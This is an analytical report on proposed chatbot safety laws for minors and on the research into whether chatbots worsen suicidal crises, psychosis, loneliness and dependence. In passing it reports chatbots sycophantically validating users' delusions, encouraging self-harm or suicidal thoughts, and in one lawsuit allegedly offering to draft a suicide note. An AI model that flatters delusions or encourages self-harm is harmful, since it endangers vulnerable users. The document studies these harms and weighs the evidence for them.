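Most of the relevant rulings concern social media, and most are preliminary. The judge decides whether the state may enforce a law while the case continues, based largely on who seems likely to win. EFF says federal courts have largely blocked laws that dictate how websites must be designed for children, and several recent decisions fit that description:

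- In November 2025 a judge blocked a Colorado requirement that social media companies tell minors about the health effects of their platforms (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025)).
- In December 2025 another blocked an Arkansas ban on features that companies know can be harmful (Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025)).
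- In February 2026 a third blocked Virginia's daily time limits for minors (DLA Piper's *Virginia's social media time-limit law for minors blocked* (2026)).

The Arkansas decision is probably the most worrying for supporters of chatbot legislation, because the People-First bill would also make companies switch off features that create certain risks. The Colorado decision matters less for notices that a chatbot is not human, because courts are usually more tolerant of required statements that are plainly true, and whether a chatbot is a machine is much less debatable than how social media affects health.

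Age checks have done better in court. In June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornography sites, and that August it let Mississippi enforce age verification for social media while a lawsuit proceeded. Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice Sues Virginia Over Social-Media Age-Verification Law* (2025) reports that Bluesky and Nextdoor then announced they would block all internet addresses in Mississippi. Their withdrawal supports opponents' warning that some companies will shut users out rather than check their ages. The Texas case is a stronger precedent for rules on sexual role-play than for a ban on all companion chatbots, since states could already keep sexually explicit material from minors.

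Courts disagree about parental consent. In June 2026 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio in a challenge to its law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis, in *Netchoice stories*, call the decision a product of moral panic and complain that it opens with horror stories and ignores evidence that the effects on children are mixed. The same month a judge in Nebraska blocked that state's age verification and consent rules but left in place a dashboard that lets parents monitor a child's posts and messages (MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026)). If courts treated the CHATBOT Act the same way, they might block its consent rule for teenagers but leave its family accounts in place. EFF dislikes both provisions.

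In August, Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, refused to stop California from enforcing its rules on personalised feeds against TikTok, Meta and YouTube. A state defending limits on chatbot memory could cite this decision, because feeds and chatbots with memory both use a child's earlier activity to decide what the child sees next.

No court appears to have ruled on a chatbot safety law as of early December 2026. In the closest decision, a federal judge refused in September to block Minnesota's ban on software that makes people in pictures appear naked, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. Challenges to chatbot laws may come soon. California's law has applied since January 2026, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* notes that Oregon's and Washington's take effect on 1 January 2027.

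Companies will probably rely on *Chiles v. Salazar*, which the Supreme Court decided in March 2026. A Colorado counsellor had challenged the state's ban on "conversion therapy" for minors. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) explains that the Court held that a law regulating talk therapy according to the counsellor's viewpoint must survive strict scrutiny. NetChoice's *SCOTUS to Colorado* interprets the decision to mean that governments cannot escape the First Amendment by relabelling speech as conduct. A rule that lets a chatbot discourage suicide but not encourage it also favours one viewpoint. However, the counsellor is a human being who means what she says, and a narrow rule to keep children alive has a better chance than most of passing strict scrutiny.

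### People who have no other help

Opponents also argue that a ban would take chatbots away from people who depend on them for support. EFF gives the example of an isolated teenager who practises social interaction with a chatbot, with the family's approval. McBain and colleagues estimate that about 8 million Americans aged 12 to 21 have asked a chatbot for mental health advice, 42.8% of them at least monthly. Among those who had asked, 91.7% found the advice helpful, although most of them called it only "somewhat" helpful. The researchers also cite a finding that four in ten teenagers with a recent major depressive episode receive no mental health services.

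Respondents who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months were more likely than others to have consulted a chatbot, which suggests that many of these 8 million people use chatbots alongside professional care. The survey does not show that they had nobody else to turn to. The researchers also caution that users may rate advice as helpful because it flatters them.

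In *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked 58 people with significant depression or anxiety where they would turn if they had suicidal thoughts. They were less inclined to turn to a chatbot than to friends and family or professionals. But after the researchers adjusted for people's general willingness to seek help, those more inclined to use a chatbot were less inclined to contact friends. This could mean that chatbots reach people who lack close friends, or that they draw people away from the friends they have. A single small survey of intentions cannot show which is true.

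Better evidence comes from a chatbot built for therapy. In a trial published in 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder to use their chatbot, Therabot, for four weeks or join a waiting list. Among participants with depression, average scores on a 27-point symptom scale fell by about 6 points in the Therabot group and by less than 3 in the waiting group. Anxiety symptoms and concerns about weight and eating also improved more with Therabot.

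The Therabot trial needed a comparison group because many people improve somewhat without treatment, as the waiting group did. But people who know they are receiving treatment often feel better for that reason alone, so it is unclear how much of the Therabot group's extra improvement came from the therapy itself. The trial also did not compare Therabot with a human therapist.

The Therabot trial's result does not carry over to companion apps. The Dartmouth team trained Therabot on conversations written to reflect established therapy, while a companion app may offer characters such as a jealous boyfriend or a vampire. Staff monitored Therabot's conversations and stepped in when a participant seemed at risk or the chatbot gave inappropriate advice. The team also excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, who resemble many of the people in the lawsuits. All the participants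 were adults, and the four-week trial was too short to reveal dependence that develops over many months.

The trial is a good reason for the law to allow supervised therapy chatbots. The CHAT Act 2.0 does this by giving mental health chatbots their own rules. The GUARD Act defines companions so broadly that it might bar a 16-year-old from using a chatbot like Therabot.

### Measures that opponents accept

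ITIF proposes a "child flag" as an alternative to checking everyone's age. Congress would require phones and computers to offer parents a setting that marks the user as a child. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block flagged users. Parents would set it once per device, and adults would not have to prove their age. However, the flag would protect only children whose parents turn it on. Legislators would also still have to decide which chatbots count as age-restricted, which has been a major difficulty with the GUARD Act.

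Ambrose also supports better parental controls, standards for AI services that do the work of licensed professionals, measures to address children's conversations about suicide, and more research. She opposes warning labels, fixed time limits and bans on targeted advertising, and warns against making a scapegoat of sycophancy. That warning is hard to reconcile with the cases in which ChatGPT endorsed a user's delusions.

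The opponents disagree about the CHATBOT Act. Ambrose calls it flawed but praises its controls over privacy settings, notifications and time spent. EFF thinks parents who want accounts with these controls should be free to choose a company that offers them, but Congress should not require every company to build them. For chatbots that harm vulnerable users, EFF recommends "targeted enforcement against bad actors" and privacy laws for everyone. EFF does not define "bad actors", so a court would have to decide which conduct qualifies, much as it would under a duty of care.

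## Do chatbots cause suicidal crises and delusions?

Much of the case for new laws depends on whether the people in the lawsuits would have become suicidal or delusional without a chatbot. The best-supported finding is that people who are already unwell turn to chatbots. Clinicians have also recorded dozens of cases in which a chatbot may have made a mental illness worse, but very few in which it seems to have made a healthy person ill. Nobody has yet measured whether chatbots have raised or lowered the number of suicides.

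### Three explanations and what they predict

A chatbot might start a crisis in someone who was well, or worsen a crisis that was already under way. It is also possible that chatbots do neither, and that people in crisis simply use them a lot, as they might also search the web at three in the morning. These explanations lead to different predictions:

| If chatbots mainly... | Who is affected | Order of events | Effect as chatbot use spreads |
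|---|---|---|---|
| start crises | Many people with no earlier symptoms | Heavy use, then symptoms | More people fall ill |
| worsen crises | Mostly people who already have symptoms | Symptoms, then heavy use, then worse symptoms | Similar numbers fall ill, but more of them need hospital care or die |
| attract people in crisis | Mostly people who already have symptoms | Symptoms, then heavy use, then the course the illness would have taken anyway | No change in illness or deaths |

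It is hard to tell whether chatbots make mental illness worse or people who are already ill are drawn to them, because heavy users would be unusually ill in either case. The difference would show only in what happens afterwards, so researchers have to follow people over time and compare them with similar people who used chatbots less.

More than one explanation can also apply to the same person. A man who stops sleeping after his divorce may turn to a chatbot because he is already unwell, and then get worse because it agrees that his ex-wife's lawyer is following him. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose a mechanism they call provisional, in which a user's existing vulnerability interacts with the chatbot's sycophancy and false statements.

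### Accounts collected by a support group

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts of harm. The Human Line Project, a support group for people affected by chatbots, collected them through a form on its website between August 2025 and early February 2026. It removed identifying details and passed 237 responses to King's College London. The researchers discarded duplicates and responses with too little detail, which left 95 accounts from people describing their own experience and 90 from people describing that of a relative, partner or friend.

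A pair of clinicians read each account and recorded whether it mentioned particular symptoms, beliefs and outcomes, and a third clinician settled disagreements. The clinicians found delusions in 102 accounts (55%). The most common theme, in 47 of the 102, was that the AI was conscious. Grandiose beliefs, such as having a special mission, were more common than beliefs about persecution. In 50 of these accounts, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Thirty-nine of the 185 people had been hospitalized, and four had died by suicide.

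The other 52 accounts of delusions do not show that chatbots challenged those beliefs. The raters worked from people's recollections, not from the chats, and the form for relatives and friends had no question about what the chatbot had written. Only three of all 185 accounts clearly described a chatbot challenging what the user believed.

The raters often disagreed about whether an account described a delusion. Before the third clinician stepped in, each pair had given the same rating 70.8% of the time, but they would sometimes have agreed by luck. Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been. It is 0 when raters do no better than chance and 1 when they always agree. For delusions it was 0.52, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 39% agreement:

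(0.708 − 0.39) ÷ (1 − 0.39) ≈ 0.52

The raters agreed perfectly on deaths by suicide, which are hard to misread, but their agreement was only 0.35 on whether the person had developed a mental illness for the first time. The second question matters most to the claim that chatbots make healthy people ill, but with agreement this low, the raters' finding of a suspected new illness in 83 accounts (45%) deserves little weight. They suspected a new illness in 59% of the accounts by relatives and friends, but only 32% of those by users themselves.

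Of the 95 people who reported on themselves, 52 said they had an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. The form for relatives and friends had no question about this. The earlier diagnoses fit better with chatbots worsening existing illness, or with people who are already ill being drawn to chatbots, than with chatbots harming people who were well. But only eight of the 95 had been diagnosed with a psychotic disorder before, and someone with a history of anxiety can still become delusional for the first time.

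The accounts cannot show that chatbots caused any of this. The form was for people who already believed a chatbot had done harm, so anyone who had found one useful in a crisis had no reason to fill it in. The researchers had no comparison group and could not check diagnoses. They also cannot estimate how common such harm is. About 900 million people use ChatGPT every week, and nobody knows what share of those harmed would find a support group's website and write to it.

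In most of the 86 accounts that included a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI admitted that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and it also let ChatGPT draw on earlier chats. The timing suggests these changes may have contributed, but the form opened in August, when events from that spring and summer were fresh in people's minds, and chatbot use was growing anyway. Morrin and colleagues present their findings as an early warning signal. Two of them receive OpenAI funding for other research, and another runs the Human Line Project, so the team's outside interests do not all favor the same conclusion.

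News stories are an even more selective source. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviewed 71 articles about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with enough detail to classify, 35 concerned a suicide, and only one cited police or medical records. Most relied on chat logs or screenshots. The support group heard far more about delusions, isolation and broken relationships, so newspaper readers could easily get the false impression that chatbot harm typically ends in death.

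### What hospital records add

Psychiatric records avoid part of this problem, because clinicians write them for other reasons and about all their patients. Researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark searched about 10.7 million notes on 53,974 people who had used one region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested.

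The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read them independently and agreed that the notes on 38 patients were compatible with harm from a chatbot. The largest group was 11 patients with delusions, followed by six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm and five with eating disorders. The notes also described 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their illness or for company.

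The 38 patients amount to 0.07% of everyone in the records, but this is not the rate of harm. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so they probably missed many cases. A note that a patient's delusion involved ChatGPT also does not show that the patient would have been well without it. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that entries describing possible harm increased over time, but growing use and greater awareness among staff would produce an increase even if chatbots had become no more dangerous. One of the researchers, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, thinks enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That is a sensible warning for a doctor to give, since caution does a patient little harm, but the records cannot prove that he is right.

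The newest clinical figures come from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, whose clinicians had noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 73 patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI, and sorted them into three groups:

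- 28 whose chatbot use had, in the raters' judgment, made their psychosis worse;
- 17 who had used a chatbot for ordinary purposes, such as finding recipes;
- 28 whose delusions involved AI, but whose notes did not mention any chatbot use.

The researchers then classified the 28 patients in the first group by the chatbot's role. They judged that it had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients, become the object of the delusion in six, and brought on symptoms in only three, who had previously been healthy. One case fitted no category.

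This is the most direct evidence so far on whether chatbots start crises or worsen them, and it clearly favours worsening. But it cannot show that chatbot use actually made the psychosis worse, because the researchers selected cases in which they judged that it had. Their judgment depended on what clinicians happened to write and how the raters read it. The split between starting and worsening is also uncertain, because psychosis often develops over months before anyone notices, and an illness that seems to begin with a chatbot may have begun earlier.

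Seventeen of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 who used chatbots for ordinary purposes. But 25 of the 28 had a history of psychiatric medication and 24 had a history of outpatient treatment, so the difference does not show that chatbots make healthy people psychotic. Bergson and colleagues conclude that people may be particularly vulnerable in the early phase of psychosis. That is plausible, since someone in that phase may still be unsure of a strange idea, and a chatbot's agreement could convince them. Another possible explanation is that doctors ask more questions, and write more down, when they first meet a patient.

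The 28 patients were 0.013% of everyone who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt. This figure is hardly comparable to OpenAI's estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania, though the researchers think they agree. The Vanderbilt figure covers patients whose doctors recorded a diagnosis and mentioned a chatbot over more than three years, while OpenAI's estimates cover worrying conversations in a single week.

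### What teenagers report

Hospital records contain little about people who never see a psychiatrist. Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, who study cyberbullying, surveyed 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 about 13 kinds of bad experience with chatbots. According to Nagata and colleagues, 14.7% reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0% that one had encouraged suicidal thoughts.

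It is not entirely clear whether the percentages describe all the teenagers or only those who had used chatbots. Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* presents the main result, that 47.1% had at least one bad experience, both ways. *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (Gallagher, 2026) treats it as a share of users, which seems more likely. If the self-harm figure is also a share of users, it amounts to about 9% of all teenagers, because only 60.2% had ever used a chatbot.

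The figures may be too high. The researchers did not see the conversations, and a teenager might count a grim line from a fictional character as encouragement. Heterosexual teenagers also reported many harms more often than gay, lesbian and bisexual teenagers did, which Hinduja and Patchin call counterintuitive because earlier research on online risks found the opposite. Some respondents may have been joking, a familiar problem in surveys of teenagers. Joking distorts rare answers most, because a few dozen joke answers can outnumber the sincere ones.

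Even if the figure is accurate, it covers only what chatbots wrote. The survey was taken at one moment, so it cannot show whether these teenagers were suicidal before the conversation or became more so after it. It does suggest that harmful replies are much more common than the lawsuits alone would indicate, which makes it more plausible that chatbots have made some crises worse.

### Distress that comes before the chatbot

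Studies that question the same people more than once can better show whether poor mental health or dependence on AI came first. Nagata and colleagues describe a study by Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) that followed a group of Chinese adolescents. Those with more anxiety and depression were more likely to depend on AI later, but those who depended on AI did not go on to have worse mental health. The teenagers who became dependent were often looking for escape or company.

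This supports the view that chatbots attract people in distress, but it is weaker evidence that chatbots do no harm. Huang and colleagues measured average anxiety and depression across a group, and an average can stay flat while a few members become dangerously ill. Their data also predate GPT-4o, the model blamed in many of the lawsuits.

People at risk of psychosis also seem to seek out chatbots. In a survey of 1,003 young adults by Buck and Maheux (2026), covered in the same review, those at higher risk had more than twice the odds of using AI intensively. They were also more likely to have had conversations involving paranoid, grandiose or conspiratorial ideas they already held. This could be because chatbots worsen symptoms or because people at risk are drawn to chatbots, and the survey can't distinguish between the two explanations.

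A trial of Sona, a mental health chatbot, incidentally produced some of the clearest evidence that suicidal thoughts come before chatbot use. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) screened 624 adults as they joined, before they had used the chatbot much. Of these, 81 (13%) said that in the past two weeks they had thought about hurting themselves or that they would be better off dead. The researchers recruited them through paid research panels, so they may not resemble people who download such an app on their own. Still, any chatbot that people use for support will have many suicidal users from the start.

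In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, and that about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025). ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), so these percentages correspond to at least 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

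These figures show how often ChatGPT deals with people in danger, but not that it caused the danger. OpenAI counted signs in conversations, not diagnoses, and said that such rare events are hard to measure. The percentages also don't show whether ChatGPT's users are more or less suicidal than other people, because many people with suicidal thoughts won't type them into a chatbot in a given week. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly one, since the same person may return week after week.

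### How many deaths to expect if chatbots have no effect

With so many users, some will die by suicide whatever the chatbot does. A rough calculation shows how many. Glasner and colleagues put the number of suicides worldwide at more than 720,000 a year. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so the average rate is:

720,000 ÷ 8,200,000,000 ≈ 8.8 per 100,000 people a year

Now suppose that ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users die by suicide at this average rate, and that ChatGPT has no effect on any of them. The expected number of deaths is:

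900,000,000 × 8.8 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 79,000 a year

That is more than 200 a day. The true figure could be quite different, because suicide rates vary greatly by age, sex and country, and ChatGPT's users are not representative of the world's population. If their suicide rate were half the global average, about 40,000 would die by suicide each year, and if it were double, about 158,000 would.

Some of these people will have told ChatGPT how they felt. If only one in a hundred did, about 790 families a year could find a disturbing conversation on a relative's phone, even if the chatbot made no difference to the death. So a few dozen or even a few hundred lawsuits over such conversations are not evidence that ChatGPT has increased the number of suicides.

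The calculation doesn't show that ChatGPT is harmless either, because it assumes from the start that ChatGPT has no effect. If ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' suicide risk by 1%, the number of deaths would rise or fall by about 790 a year. A change of that size could easily go unnoticed in national suicide figures, which vary by more than that for other reasons.

The figure of 79,000 also cannot rule out that a chatbot caused harm in a particular case. For example, it has no bearing on whether ChatGPT's alleged offer to draft a suicide note for Adam Raine made his death more likely. Many people with heart disease will die this year whatever their pharmacists do, but that does not excuse a pharmacist who gave one of them the wrong drug. An average for ChatGPT is also very weak evidence about a companion app like the one Sewell Setzer used, whose users may be younger and lonelier and may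 talk to it for hours.

People also developed psychosis before chatbots existed, and some had delusions about the technology of their time, such as radio or television. The 28 Vanderbilt patients with delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use suggest that AI has become another such subject, though some of their doctors may not have asked about chatbots. Even so, ChatGPT's presence in a patient's delusion is poor evidence that talking to ChatGPT produced it.

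### Many deaths and one death

Knowing whether chatbots increase suicides across a population would not settle whether one contributed to a particular death, or vice versa.

If ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by 20%, then on the figures above, suicides among them would rise from 79,000 to about 94,800 a year. The additional 15,800 deaths would be a public health disaster, but they would make up only one in six of the total, so a family knowing only this statistic could not say that ChatGPT had probably caused their relative's death. In general, if a product multiplies the risk by R, the share of suicides among its users that would not otherwise have happened is (R − 1) ÷ R, which exceeds one half only when the risk more than doubles.

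A chatbot can also reduce the total number of suicides while contributing to some of them. Suppose it prevents 1,000 suicides in a year and contributes to 100 that would not otherwise have happened. A study of the whole population would correctly find that the chatbot saved lives, with 900 fewer deaths overall, but that finding would not refute the complaints of the 100 families.

To judge whether a chatbot caused a particular person's crisis or delusion, doctors and courts need to know what the person was like beforehand, what the chatbot wrote, and whether a plan or belief changed after a certain reply. Chat transcripts can supply some of this information, but the answer is often still uncertain, as two cases from British hospitals illustrate.

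*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to hospital after a week of cold symptoms, confusion and no sleep. She had grandiose delusions and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents found thousands of chatbot messages on her phone, going back three months. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, the replies suggested that she had supernatural powers.

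The order of events is consistent with the chatbot having started the illness, and her delusions resemble its replies. But she also had a fever, and both physical illness and lack of sleep can cause confusion and hallucinations. The chatbot might have supplied the content of her delusions without causing the illness, in which case she would have become psychotic without it, but with different delusions.

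*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a man whose treatment included restricting his access to the chatbot. He improved, but nobody can say how much the chatbot had helped keep him ill, because he was also in hospital and receiving an antipsychotic, drugs for sleep and agitation, and psychological help. He continued to improve in the last weeks even though he was no longer taking the antipsychotic as prescribed. His doctors still had good reason to restrict the chatbot, just as they might limit visits from a friend who kept encouraging his delusions.

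### Data that could settle the population question

Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, who work for the counselling service Crisis Text Line, found no study that had followed young people over time to see how chatbots affect their suicide risk or their willingness to seek help (*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, 2026). Almost all the research they reviewed tests chatbots with messages that researchers wrote. Such tests can identify dangerous replies but can't show how replies affect the people who read them.

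To test whether chatbots cause crises, researchers could recruit people before they are in crisis, record their symptoms and sleep, log their chatbot use and see who becomes ill. If chatbots start crises, heavy users who were well at the beginning should fall ill more often than similar people who use chatbots less. If chatbots worsen crises, the difference should appear mainly among people who already had symptoms. If chatbots only attract people in distress, the difference should disappear when researchers compare people who were equally unwell at the start.

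Suicide is so rare, at 8.8 deaths per 100,000 people a year, that such a study would have to be enormous. To reliably detect a 20% higher rate in one of two equal groups, researchers would need about 940 deaths, which means following roughly ten million people for a year. Suicide attempts and emergency admissions for psychosis are more common, so a smaller study could detect a change in those.

The quickest way to get numbers on this scale would be to link existing health records with records of chatbot use. Denmark and its neighbours have national registers of hospital admissions and causes of death, but these do not record who uses a chatbot. OpenAI knows who uses ChatGPT and for how long, but it does not ordinarily learn who has gone into hospital or died. Both kinds of record are highly sensitive, so linking them would need strict legal protection and independent researchers. The companies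 have little incentive to volunteer, because the results could be used against them in court.

Sudden changes to a product offer another way to test whether chatbots cause harm. If the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 made people ill, psychosis admissions should have risen among ChatGPT users soon after its release and fallen after OpenAI withdrew it, with no similar pattern among users of other chatbots. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors in November 2025, so researchers could compare self-harm among 17-year-olds who lost access with self-harm among 18-year-olds who kept it. They would have to allow for the distress of losing a companion, which could temporarily increase self-harm even if the app had been harmful.

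An experiment would give the firmest evidence. Researchers could not ethically assign suicidal people to a chatbot they believed was dangerous, but a company introducing a new safeguard could choose at random which users receive it first. Any later difference between the two groups in hospital admissions or suicide attempts would be due to the safeguard, apart from chance. This would measure how much harm the safeguard prevents rather than how much the chatbot causes in total, which may be more useful to a legislator deciding whether to require the safeguard.

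## Does chatbot companionship make people lonelier or more dependent?

Loneliness is common enough that researchers have tested how chatbots affect it in trials with a few hundred or a few thousand participants, whereas a study of suicide, which is much rarer, needs millions. A conversation with a companion chatbot usually makes people feel less lonely for a while. Trials lasting several weeks have mostly found no lasting change. People who stay heavily engaged with a companion over a year report slightly lower well-being, but nobody has shown that the chatbot causes this.

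### What a single survey can show

As with mental illness, a survey taken at one moment cannot show whether chatbots made people lonely or lonely people sought out chatbots. Something else, such as a move to a new city, may have caused both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

A survey that compares chatbot users with non-users can make a helpful chatbot look harmful. If a chatbot reduces a man's loneliness from nine to seven on a ten-point scale, he will still be lonelier than a neighbour who scores four and has never wanted a chatbot.

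*Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) sorts 467 surveyed adults who use AI socially into five groups by how close they felt to the chatbot. People with closer bonds were much more likely to report feeling connected and cared for, but the groups differed little in loneliness. Sahandi and Banks suggest that AI meets an immediate need without curing a deeper lack of human contact. Alternatively, the loneliest people may have formed the closest bonds and then become less lonely, until they were about as lonely as everyone else.

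Repeated surveys of the same people can show whether loneliness or chatbot use increased first, but they cannot rule out that something else, such as a divorce between two surveys, caused both. Randomised trials can rule this out, but they tend to be short, and researchers often pay participants to use a chatbot they did not choose.

### Relief after a conversation

The best evidence that companions help comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2024), which included a week-long experiment. Participants rated their loneliness before and after a daily session with a chatbot, and it was lower afterward on all seven days. On four of those days, they were also significantly less lonely after the session than a control group.

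De Freitas (2026), one of the researchers, later reviewed this work and other studies in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. According to the review, talking to a chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube or writing a journal. The main reason seemed to be that people felt heard. But the benefit did not build up from one session to the next.

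The review also describes a trial in which texting a randomly chosen human peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting a supportive chatbot. The comparison was not quite fair, because the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier chats. In another study, college students who used a well-being app for six weeks became less lonely than students who received nothing, and felt more connected to their university.

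These results suggest that the effect depends on what the chatbot replaces. For a lonely person, an hour with a companion chatbot is probably better than an hour watching videos, but worse than an hour texting a potential friend.

### Trials lasting several weeks

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Of these, 155 completed the study. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a score covering friendships, belonging and support) or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company than the word-game group after one and two weeks, but not after three.

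People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships, mostly positive ones. This is a correlation within the chatbot group, and people who enjoyed the app may have rated everything about it more generously. Participants with poor mental health, low self-esteem or high loneliness were no more likely than others to report an effect. Replika also did not prove especially habit-forming. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of those who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it, compared with 62% for the word games.

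The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. With about 78 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a difference of at least roughly 0.45 standard deviations, enough to move an average person past about a sixth of the population. Larger studies have found much smaller effects.

The trial that critics of chatbots cite most often is larger but was designed to test a different question. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less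 sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores.

However, the researchers let participants choose how long to talk, and daily averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion report, lists the questions the researchers registered in advance, which concern voice and topic. Someone who had a miserable month may have talked longer because of it, so the trial's evidence on heavy use is no stronger than a repeated survey's.

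Two versions of the paper also differ on voice and topic. The March 2025 version reported that voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users, once the researchers accounted for time spent. The abstract of what appears to be a later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effect from any assigned condition. The safest conclusion is that neither voice nor topic made a reliable difference.

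Average loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly during the month. Because the study had no group that didn't use ChatGPT, Fang and colleagues could not rule out holidays or the season as the cause. Dependence was low for most people, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence on attachment, from a trial of 2,028 British adults. The researchers adjusted a model's internal calculations to make five versions of it, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and personal. They randomly assigned each participant a version to talk to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

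The warmer versions left people about six points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended than the colder versions did, and about six points keener to seek AI companionship in future. Warmth had no discernible effect on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. The estimated improvement was 0.04 standard deviations, with a margin of error that ran from slightly harmful to slightly helpful. Conversations with the warmer versions improved people's mood a little more, but this advantage shrank over the weeks.

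Of the participants, 23% became more reluctant to part from the chatbot while their enjoyment of it declined. Kirk and colleagues regard this pattern as a sign of developing dependence. They estimate that a warm version of the chatbot produced one extra case for every 23 people, and one for every 11 among those who also discussed emotional subjects. The researchers did not test whether the attachment was damaging anyone's life, so these figures are not rates of emotional dependence in the usual sense. They do show that a chatbot's manner can make ordinary adults more attached to it within a month without making them less lonely.

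### Two weeks without AI

All these trials gave people a chatbot. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked for messages sent from other devices.

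Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. People in this group also saw more people in person and felt better supported, but their mood and general well-being did not improve significantly. Two weeks after the trial, those who answered a further survey were still less lonely than the control group.

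This is the best evidence so far that chatbots can displace human contact, but it mostly concerns ordinary tasks. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of participants, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations they shared. Some described asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas instead of asking ChatGPT as they normally would. A chatbot might therefore reduce contact by removing small reasons to talk to people, even if the user never treats it as a friend.

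Time spent with the chatbot doesn't explain the result well. The heaviest users did not gain the most from stopping, as they should have if ChatGPT had mainly been replacing time with friends. People who had held an account for longer gained more. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI may become part of people's routines over time, so that giving it up changes more of their day.

The trial's results warrant caution. Participants knew they had given up AI, so some may have made a special effort to see people or reported more contact because they expected it. Only people willing to stop for $40 a week could take part, which probably excluded many of those most attached to a chatbot. About 26% of the one-day group did not complete the final survey, compared with 14% of the 14-day group. The researchers got similar results when they adjusted for this, but they could only use what they knew about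 the people who left.

### Character.AI users a year later

The longest study of companion users is *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), led by researchers at Stanford University. They surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how intensively people used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them.

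Heavy users tended to stay heavy users, and they became more likely to use chatbots for companionship and to confide in them. This suggests that frequent use that began for other reasons can develop into a companion relationship. People who remained more engaged reported lower well-being at the second survey, after the researchers adjusted for well-being at the first.

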